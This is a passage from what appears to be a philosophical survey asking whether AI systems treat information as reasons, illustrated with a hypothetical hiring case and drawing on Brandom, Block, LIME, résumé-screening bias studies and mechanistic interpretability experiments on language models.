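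Graff allows that a system without moral reasons might be "functionally moral", meaning it responds to the morally important features of a situation. We cannot trust AI systems to do this across a wide range of situations, because they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features matter. It may be feasible in limited domains, though, and the dissertation develops a formal model for this purpose. The model treats reasons as the premises of rules that hold unless something defeats them. It gives both premises and rules numerical values, so that several reasons can add up and one reason can bear on another. In principle, a network could learn these values in training. Such a model could presumably represent the bribe as both cancelling April's degree and counting against her, the kind of detail Baum and colleagues want.

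So Graff does not object to functional notions as such. The dissertation separates being functionally moral from having moral reasons. Baum and colleagues could likewise separate treating information functionally as a reason from having a motivating reason, but they chose to use one term for both.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to reach a more favourable view of machines. For Brandom, to make a claim is to take on a commitment, a little like making a promise. Other people can ask what entitles you to the claim and hold you to what follows from it. If you claim that April is inexperienced, you are not entitled to claim also that she has ten years of relevant experience, and if someone shows you that she has, you must withdraw the first claim. Brandom calls this the game of giving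 and asking for reasons. Marchettoni argues that an AI system that can play the game can be in the "space of reasons", where claims need justification and can provide it, and that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent this.

Brandom's standard concerns what a system can do in conversation with others rather than what happens inside it. A program that prints a ranking and cannot respond to a challenge does not meet it. Language models are the natural candidates, since they can defend a claim and withdraw it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies the standard to them by asking whether a model that explains itself is really undertaking commitments that it can lose its right to and has to repair, or only producing text that looks like reasons.

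Brandom's philosophy can also be used to argue against the machines. *The Testimony Gap* argues that if asserting something is an action for which one is answerable, then only a moral agent can give reasons. Those who hold that machines can't be responsible for what they do should therefore also hold that machines can't answer for what they assert. Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, draws on Brandom and Wittgenstein to argue that current language models only conform to regularities that look like rules. Boghossian used the same distinction, between following a rule and conforming to it, against dispositions. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as playing the game of giving and asking for reasons. A language model may qualify if making the right moves, including retractions, is enough, but it probably does not if the player has to be someone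 whom we can properly hold to her word.

In an earlier paper, *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, Marchettoni (2014) argues that talk about normative attitudes can be translated into talk about dispositions, without using any normative terms. This complicates matters for Graff. If Marchettoni is right, the attitudes that motivating reasons involve are dispositions, so it is no longer mysterious how dispositions could ground them, and a machine could in principle have them. But Marchettoni meant this as a criticism of Brandom, who wanted to explain how norms arise from attitudes. Marchettoni concludes that the explanation fails to distinguish norms from mere regularities in behaviour. Anyone who uses the translation to defend machines has to accept that human attitudes, too, might involve less than we thought.

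### What is left of "motivating"

Marchettoni's article on AI appeared on 9 July 2025, a few weeks before Graff's, so it is not a reply. The papers from autumn 2026 that attribute agency or responsiveness to AI systems are more generous than Graff's, but the attribution is based on how well such descriptions work or how flexibly the systems behave, and Graff considers that kind of evidence insufficient.

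Baum and colleagues can still reply that they never credited the system with normative attitudes. Three of them can't rely on this reply when they go further, as in their talk on AI systems' practical reasons and reasoning. There they need either to credit the system with a normative attitude or to argue that practical reasoning doesn't require one.

The reply has a drawback even in the original paper. If we take away the agent's view of what favoured the action, only part of an ordinary motivating reason remains. The information in April's file is about something and can be true or false, so Herbert can compare it with the facts. It also contributed to the ranking, in a certain direction and to a certain degree. A power cut that stopped the program would share only the causal contribution. But nothing in this description corresponds to being *moved*. A thermostat also contains information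 that can be wrong and that pushes its output in one direction, so on the functional account it treats a reading of 17 degrees as a reason to turn on the heating. Dennett would accept this, but most people who ask for someone's motivating reasons have more in mind.

The accounts of human and animal action suggest conditions that could be restored without requiring the system to reason in Boghossian's sense. One could follow Glock and reserve "motivating" for information that a system uses in pursuit of a goal that can vary independently of that information. This would exclude April's hiring program but might include some language models. Or one could follow Dretske and require that the information have its effect because of what it indicates. Many trained networks would then have motivating reasons, while a hand-written table with the same outputs would have none. Neither condition would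 satisfy Graff or Singh, since neither requires an attitude about what favours what. Still, with either condition, the word "motivating" would restrict which information counts. On Dretske's version, someone who had seen every ranking the system could produce might still not know whether it had any motivating reasons.

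## What a system's inputs and outputs can show

If the hiring system treats April's short work history as a reason against her, in the functional sense, then a longer history should sometimes improve her score or rank. Anyone who can submit a file can test this with an intervention, which is an experiment that changes an input, or something inside the system, and records what happens to the output. Changing an input requires no access to the system's workings, so Herbert could do it even if the maker keeps the program secret.

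### Changing one entry

In the simplest test, Herbert submits April's file twice, once as it is and once with eight more years of experience. If her rank rises, the experience entry affects it. If her rank stays the same, the system may still use experience. She may be so far from the cutoff that eight more years make no difference, or the system may infer her experience from the dates of her past jobs.

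Changing only one thing is also harder than it sounds. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, a male and a female version for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's past jobs, education and skills stayed the same. Five older language models then estimated salaries, acting as either a recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

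But besides names, honorifics and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with adjectives like "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. Keita and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue separately, using four of the models and 300 résumés. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, honorific and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the difference came from the wording, though someone who had seen only the first result might have said that the models treated being a woman as a reason for a lower salary.

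### A simpler model of one case

Herbert cannot test every entry of a long file this way, let alone every combination of entries. A feature attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces one such method, LIME, which is designed to work on any classifier without access to its internals.

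LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph. It makes many copies with some of the parts missing and runs the system on each copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts the system's outputs from which parts were present. In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

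Here f is the system and g is one of a set G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f, and πₓ gives errors more weight on copies closer to x. Ω measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" picks the g with the smallest total of L and Ω, so LIME looks for a model that imitates f well near x and is simple enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, which give each part a weight and add up the weights of the parts that are present. The error is then

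L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts it kept. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by a number that shrinks as the copy gets further from x. Ω is infinite for any model that uses more than a chosen number of parts, which simply rules out longer explanations.

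Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built the wolf-and-husky classifier that Zerilli discusses to be a bad one, so that they could test whether LIME would expose it. They trained it on only 20 photographs, in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using. After the students had also seen LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned it. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

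Baum and colleagues also use this example, and say that if the reason for the answer "wolf" is that the image shows snow, we can tell that the model is in error. This claim goes slightly beyond what LIME shows, which is which patches of the picture mattered, but not what about them mattered. Since a light background was enough, the classifier may have been responding to paleness rather than snow, and for a person these would be two different motivating reasons.

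LIME can also find faults that nobody planted. A classifier that labeled online posts as being about atheism or Christianity was 94% accurate on posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation of one answer gave weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on websites about the two subjects, it was only 57.3% accurate.

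The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. If a classifier calls any sepia photograph "retro", removing patches will not reveal why, because every remaining patch is still sepia. And if a system's behaviour is highly non-linear even around the case in question, no linear model can approximate it well. April's bribe is a problem of the second kind.

### The bribe and the Yale degree

Baum and colleagues want an explanation to show whether the bribe cancelled April's degree, counted against her, or did both. An invented example shows how much of this a test from outside can reveal. Let Y be 1 if an applicant attended Yale and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if a bribe got her in and 0 otherwise. The system recommends anyone with a score of 2 or more. Under rule 1 the bribe only cancels the degree, under rule 2 it only counts against the applicant, and under rule 3 it does both.

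| Applicant | Y | B | Rule 1: 3Y(1−B) | Rule 2: 3Y−2B | Rule 3: 3Y(1−B)−2B | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Yale, no bribe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yale, no bribe | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Yale after a bribe (April) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | No |
| A bribe got her a place, but she never attended | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | No |

All three rules recommend the same applicant, so under each of them the system would have recommended April without the bribe, and Herbert cannot use this fact to tell the rules apart. The fact also concerns only her file, with the bribe removed and Yale kept. In her actual life, she might never have got into Yale without the bribe, and the system does not recommend applicants with neither Yale nor a bribe.

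The rules do give April different scores: 0 under rule 1, 1 under rule 2 and −2 under rule 3. The scores also show each of the bribe's roles separately. Yale adds 3 points for applicants without a bribe, so if it adds nothing for applicants with one, the bribe cancels the degree. If the bribe lowers the score of someone who never attended, it counts against her in its own right. That comparison requires the applicant in the bottom row, and such people are presumably rare. Without her, the scores would fit the rule 3Y−5B just as well as rule 3. Under that rule, the bribe counts more heavily against April but doesn't cancel anything.

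Many systems show users a shortlist but no scores. Herbert could still work out April's score if another entry adds a known amount, say one point for each year of experience. He would add years to her file until the system recommended her. This would take two extra years under rule 1, one under rule 2 and four under rule 3.

LIME with a linear model would mislead him. Applied to the recommendations, it would give the same explanation under all three rules, because the data would be the same. Applied to the scores under rule 1, with the four cases weighted equally, it would give Yale +1.5 and the bribe −1.5. The bribe would seem to count against April, although under rule 1 it only cancels her degree. A linear model adds up separate contributions and cannot represent one fact changing the weight of another. To represent the bribe properly, a simple model would need a term for Yale and the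 bribe together. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that LIME's explanations are only a starting point for reason explanations.

### A table with the same scores

Suppose an engineer replaces rule 3 with a table of its four scores. The new program finds the applicant's row and prints 0, 3, −2 or −2. It never awards points for Yale, cancels them or deducts anything for the bribe. But it gives the same output as rule 3 for every input, so no test from outside could reveal the change.

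Even a program that calculates the scores could do so in more than one way. Rule 3 is algebraically the same as 3Y−2B−3YB. A program that followed this version step by step would give April full credit for Yale, deduct 2 points for the bribe, and then deduct another 3 because someone bought the degree. We can't tell from the scores whether the program cancels the credit for the degree or adds a second penalty.

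Baum and colleagues say that information is a reason because of its "role". If they mean just a pattern in how outputs depend on inputs, the bribe has the same role in all these programs, and Herbert can discover it by testing. But if they mean a step in a process, he can't discover the bribe's role that way.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) uses a much larger table to argue that behaviour does not settle whether something is intelligent, meaning roughly that it has thought or reason. The table would list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly, an enormous but finite number. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It answers each later sentence in the same way, picking from the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine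 would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do, just as Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour is not intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this reply is right about conversation, it does not help with the four scores. The table and rule 3 behave identically, so any difference between them has to be in the process.

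The table gives the functional account some support. If the table treats the bribe as a reason but reasons only in the deflationary sense, then a system can treat something as a reason without reasoning in the non-deflationary sense. An opponent can avoid this conclusion by denying, as Dretske would, that the table treats anything as a reason. But then no tests of inputs and outputs would be enough to show that a system has reasons, because the table would pass all of them.

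### Tables too large to build

One objection is that nobody could build such a table for a realistic system. Block estimates very roughly that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a counterexample only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that anyone who redefines intelligence to exclude giant tables has already agreed that the inner process matters.

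The reply works equally well against the claim that treating inputs as reasons entails reasoning. It does not help settle whether a given system in fact reasons, because what anyone could build matters a great deal to that question. A form with 30 yes-or-no entries has about a billion possible combinations, and a computer can easily store a score for each. A form with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to store. If a program gives sensible scores for whatever long forms people submit, it cannot be looking them all up, so it must have a way of getting from entries to scores that needs less storage.

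Success on new cases does not show how a system reaches its answers, since both versions of rule 3 would handle new applicants equally well. Block also imagines a computer that imitates a person without an enormous table, by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. He thinks it would not be intelligent either. This is more debatable than his claim about the table, because the simulation would have to track whatever goes on in her brain when she thinks.

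Language models are not giant tables, Millière and Buckner point out, because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only so much. A more sophisticated sceptic says that they succeed only on cases close enough to their training examples. To test this, researchers need cases that differ from the training data in a known way. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on sentences in which the verb came right next to its subject still made the two agree when many words separated them. A comparable test for a hiring system might use something that never came up in past applications but affects the value of a familiar qualification, as the bribe does.

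Failure on new cases can be misleading too. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "robustness strategy" of arguing that a model lacks an ability because it fails on slightly altered versions of a task. The argument works only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. For example, language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so the mistake reflects how they take in text more than how they reason. Likewise, if a fault makes the hiring program read April's ten years of experience as one, her low rank does not show that the program gives too little weight to experience.

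### Résumé tests on language models

Some employers now screen applicants with general-purpose language models. To test such models, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, collected 186 real job descriptions and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, to create pairs in which they knew which candidate was better. They also made pairs with equal qualifications, in which they varied the wording and added signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

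When two candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, picked the better one in 98% or 99% of pairs. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87% or 93%. Most of their errors were failures to choose, and they seldom picked the weaker candidate. When candidates for software engineering jobs were equally qualified, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 18% of the time.

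This is good evidence that qualifications affect these models' choices in the right direction, as the functional sense requires. A choice between equal candidates is harder to interpret. Since the wording also differed, a single choice might have nothing to do with race or gender, and only a lopsided pattern over many pairs would suggest that it did. Castleman and colleagues found such a pattern when they made the models choose. Several models picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

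Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran a similar test on four newer models and compared different ways of asking for a judgement. They used one résumé for each of 14 jobs, made 14 altered versions of each résumé, and ran every version 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which removing three required qualifications had the expected effect.

| Model | Lower average score | Shortlisted less often |
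|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 |

As in the bribery example, the scores changed when the recommendations did not. MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 without the three qualifications, but the model still shortlisted every version every time. The cutoff that best matched its shortlisting decisions across all the résumés was 53, and 59.5 is above that. Someone who saw only the shortlists might have concluded that the model ignored the qualifications.

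Irrelevant features of the input also affected the models' choices. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at once, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time if it came first. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that adding gibberish to a moral question shifted GPT-5.2's choices when the people involved differed in wealth, but not when they differed in age or gender. DeepSeek V3.2's choices did not shift. If a reason is anything in the input that affects the output, the order of the résumés and the gibberish were reasons. To exclude them, the functional account has to require that a reason be information about something relevant to the choice, and that requirement cannot come from a test of inputs and outputs.

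A model can also be fairly good on average and still unreliable about any one person. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave several small open models resumes that showed the same competence in different wording and layout. Llama-3.1-8B, the best at identifying stronger candidates, still reversed 29.6% of its decisions when only the presentation changed.

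This matters for Herbert's suspicion that April's race and sex lowered her rank. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames that indicate caste in India. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé for an IT job 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar and the name Pooja Duraisamy, and when they removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. They found such gaps by searching the results afterwards, so some may be due to chance. But a system whose average bias is zero could still have marked April down because of her name. To find out, Herbert would have to submit her file many times under different names.

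## What experiments on a model's internal workings can show

Two programs can give April the same score of −2 in different ways. One withholds the credit for Yale because of the bribe, and the other gives the credit and then deducts it. No test from outside can tell them apart, but someone who can open the programs can do so by switching off the step that awards points for Yale. April's score stays at −2 in the first program, because that step was already giving her nothing, and falls to −5 in the second, because the deduction still applies. A program that looks up her score in a table has no such step to switch off.

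A trained neural network is harder to interpret, because nobody wrote its steps or labelled its parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field partly by requiring that its explanations describe causes within the model and that a test could prove them wrong.

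### Finding a state and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value, called its activation. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. A pattern of activations can stand for something outside the network, such as a place or a qualification. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content, and researchers have to identify both.

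Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned to play the board game Othello. A probe could predict from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square. But a network may carry information that it never uses, so the probe's success did not show that the activation pattern affected the network's play. The researchers therefore changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, and the network made moves that suited a white tile better. If the network had not used the pattern, its moves would have stayed the same.

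A probe tests only whether a state carries information about something, which is enough for the state to represent that thing on one view of what gives a state its content. On another view, a state's content depends on how the system uses it, which an intervention tests. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly think content depends on both information and use.

Interventions can also measure how much a state matters. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) runs a model three times on a question that takes several steps to answer. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the name of the thing the question is about. The third is normal except that one activation, at word position i and layer l, comes from the noisy run. The effect of that activation is

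IE(i, l) = P_clean(o) − P_patch(o)

where o is the correct answer, P_clean is its probability in the first run and P_patch its probability in the third. A large difference means that the model's answer depended heavily on that activation.

The effect of an intervention also depends on when researchers make it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that work through a problem in a series of hidden steps instead of writing them out. When the researchers replaced the activations at the start of the series with those from a problem with a different intermediate result, the model gave the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The same replacement at the fifth hidden step did this in only 0.5% of cases. Evidently, the model had mostly finished using the intermediate result by then.

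### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably think that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might have done something similar, or it might just have learned from a similar sentence that "Austin" comes next.

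A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced each other and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for the word "capital", led to "Austin".

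The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. They then found the California features by asking the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

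This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate premise, because it answered with the capital of California, which would be right if Dallas were in California. If the model had merely stored "Austin" as the end of that sentence, its answer would not have depended on an internal representation of Texas. Interfering with the model might then have made it lose the answer, but there is no obvious reason why it would have produced California's capital.

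Features for Dallas also had direct positive connections to features for Austin. This shortcut suggests that the model partly remembered the answer while also working it out. The swap shows that the two-step route can outweigh the shortcut, but not how much each contributes in normal operation. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off. "It said Austin because Dallas is in Texas" is therefore probably true but incomplete, and Baum and colleagues allow reason explanations to be incomplete.

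Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. We therefore can't assume that language models generally work this way.

### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic seems a better place than geography to look for a general procedure, because there are too many sums to memorise and an exact method exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between problems to find the parts of each model that mattered. In Llama3-8B, these parts alone accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

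Most of these neurons responded to a narrow pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a more likely answer. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the most important neurons this way. The model answers 158 because many neurons each make that answer slightly more likely, and the small increases add up. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and regard it as neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table.

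They then switched off all the neurons belonging to one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics that fitted a given problem lowered accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

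The study has two important limits. The researchers defined the heuristics by patterns that people can recognise, and the models might divide up numbers in other ways. These models also take in a number like 226 as a single unit, so they cannot easily use the digit-by-digit method that children learn. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that heuristics and a more exact method may coexist in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one route to compute the last digit of a sum and another to compute its rough size. The model uses some of the same features in quite different contexts that also require addition.

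The bag of heuristics counts against the view that a model subtracts by following the rule for subtraction, but less clearly against the idea that a system treats its inputs as reasons. When Herbert weighs April's experience against her grades and her languages, each consideration also pushes him some way towards a decision, and no single rule settles it. A hiring system with a bag of heuristics might do something similar. But it would sound odd to say that a model's reason for answering "158" was that 226 is even. The functional account seems to imply this, because the evenness of 226 is information in the input and helps determine the output.

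### Tests on newer models

The strongest follow-up to the Dallas experiment so far is on the Claude 4.5 models, which are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, though Anthropic has released newer ones since. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their "Jacobian lens" finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction in its activations that tends to make it say that word, now or later. It does this by averaging the effects of small changes over a thousand texts:

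J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

Here h_l,t is the model's state at layer l and word position t, and h_final,t′ is its state in the final layer at the same position or a later one. E is the average. Averaging picks out states that generally dispose the model to say a word, not just in one particular sentence.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed a state for "spider", although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that state with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have missed the state that mattered.

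Swapping the state for "ant" appears to change an intermediate step in the model's computation rather than insert the answer "6" directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing it with swapping the answers themselves. If the first swap worked only because the state for "ant" already contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth in the model, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. They also replaced the state for France with the state for China in questions about France's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. A state that carried only the name of a capital could not have done this. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They were most reliable for countries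 and worked poorly for number words.

The researchers also tested a choice, which is closer to what a hiring system does. The model read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and then had to pick A or B. An internal state for repeating the choice appeared when A had made it happy, and one for switching appeared when A had made it sad. When the researchers swapped these states, the model's choice reversed in both cases.

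Another of their experiments shows why finding a state is not enough to establish what it does. The model read a passage in Spanish, and a state for "Spanish" appeared whatever the researchers asked it to do. When they swapped this state for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. Someone who had only observed the state might have wrongly concluded that it caused the model to continue in Spanish.

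Models that take in images show a similar effect. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gave a model an image of a Canadian flag and asked it to name the administrative division containing the country's capital. Changing the model's internal states for the country turned the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The paper studied 40 such cases and found that changing the states for the country alone could redirect the answer, but also changing those for the capital gave better control.

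### Neurons as reasons

Unlike these studies, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) is an attempt to find reasons. It uses a mathematical theory in which reasons are like forces that add up and can oppose each other.

The method starts with a set of situations in which someone could use the network, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in all these situations. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true.

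To find out how strongly a neuron supports a proposition A, one assigns each situation w a starting probability b(w), usually the same for all. One then updates these probabilities with the reasons vector r:

b′(w) = b(w) · exp(r(w)) / Σ b(v) · exp(r(v))

Situations in which the neuron is more active become more probable, and the sum over all situations v keeps the total at 1. The neuron's strength for A is half the logarithm of the factor by which this changes the odds of A:

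D = ½ · log( [b′(A) / b′(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] )

A positive strength means the neuron supports A, and a negative strength means it counts against A. A hypothetical neuron in a hiring system illustrates this.

| Applicant | Little experience? | Attended Yale? | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 |

The update raises the odds that an applicant has little experience from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so the neuron supports "this applicant has little experience" with a strength of 1. It also raises the odds that the applicant attended Yale from 3:1 to about 15.8:1, so the neuron supports "this applicant attended Yale" with a strength of 0.83. Yet the neuron was inactive for applicant 3, who attended Yale. It supports the Yale claim only because both inexperienced applicants in this small sample went there. The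 strengths are therefore correlations, and testing whether the network uses the neuron accordingly requires interventions.

Hornischer and Leitgeb carried out such interventions on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. In one layer, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. The network then gave a different answer every time, for every digit except 1. Making the network output a particular wrong digit was harder. Reversing the 20 neurons most relevant to that digit worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

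Another experiment tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. Reversing the five neurons that most strongly supported a positive verdict, and setting the five that counted most strongly against it to their average values, turned 97.9% of correct positive verdicts negative. A similar intervention turned 98.6% of correct negative verdicts positive. These results show that the neurons strongly influence the verdict. But the neurons were in the model's last layer, just before the answer, so the results provide little evidence about any steps that led to the verdict.

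"Reason" here means an epistemic reason, something that counts in favour of believing a proposition, as black clouds count in favour of believing it will rain. The neuron's activity is a reason in the sense that it makes certain propositions more probable to anyone who starts with the probabilities b, but the neuron itself does not have a reason. The researchers choose those probabilities, and the method does not show that the network has beliefs of its own that the neuron could change. So the formula does not identify a motivating reason.

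Together with a successful intervention, though, it comes close to the functional sense Baum and colleagues have in mind. It even gives the consideration a direction and a weight, as they want a reason explanation to do. Herbert would still need to know what the neuron responds to. If he learns only that neuron 40 counted against shortlisting April, he has nothing to check in her CV. He also needs to know that it strongly supports "this applicant has little experience", and that this is more than an accident of the sample. Any neuron in any network has a reasons vector, so having one can't be what distinguishes a reason from a mere cause.

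### From concepts to propositions

A premise can be true or false. "Dallas is in Texas" is a premise, but "Texas" is only a concept. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers found and replaced an internal state that stood for Texas. Calling that internal state a premise assumes that the model represented Texas *as* the US state containing Dallas. The swap supports this assumption but doesn't quite prove it.

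Chalmers argues that research on AI should close this gap. Most methods reveal which concepts are active, but if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system might believe that members of a certain group are often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal. The difference would matter to April, because a system might represent the fact that the company rarely hired Black women, or it might aim to keep not hiring them.

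Propositional interpretability would explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Chalmers sets it the task of "thought logging", or recording a system's important attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. "Reason logging" would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. For the hiring system, such a log could give Herbert almost exactly the information he wants, by recording that the system judged April to have attended Yale, judged that a bribe got her in, and then gave no weight to the degree.

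Researchers can so far produce only fragments of such logs. In work that Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues used one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the model had connected with which country. This let them read off facts like "Greg lives in Italy". Other researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably have made the connection both ways. It is also unclear how to extend these methods from belief-like states to goals.

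Chalmers argues that researchers can define "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, in answer to some philosophers who will object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or goals. Even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, since it represents the present temperature and aims at another. Baum and colleagues treat the word "reason" in the same way, and their approach has the same limitation. A log of attitudes that a thermostat can have would not show that a system has beliefs in the ordinary sense, or that it reasons.

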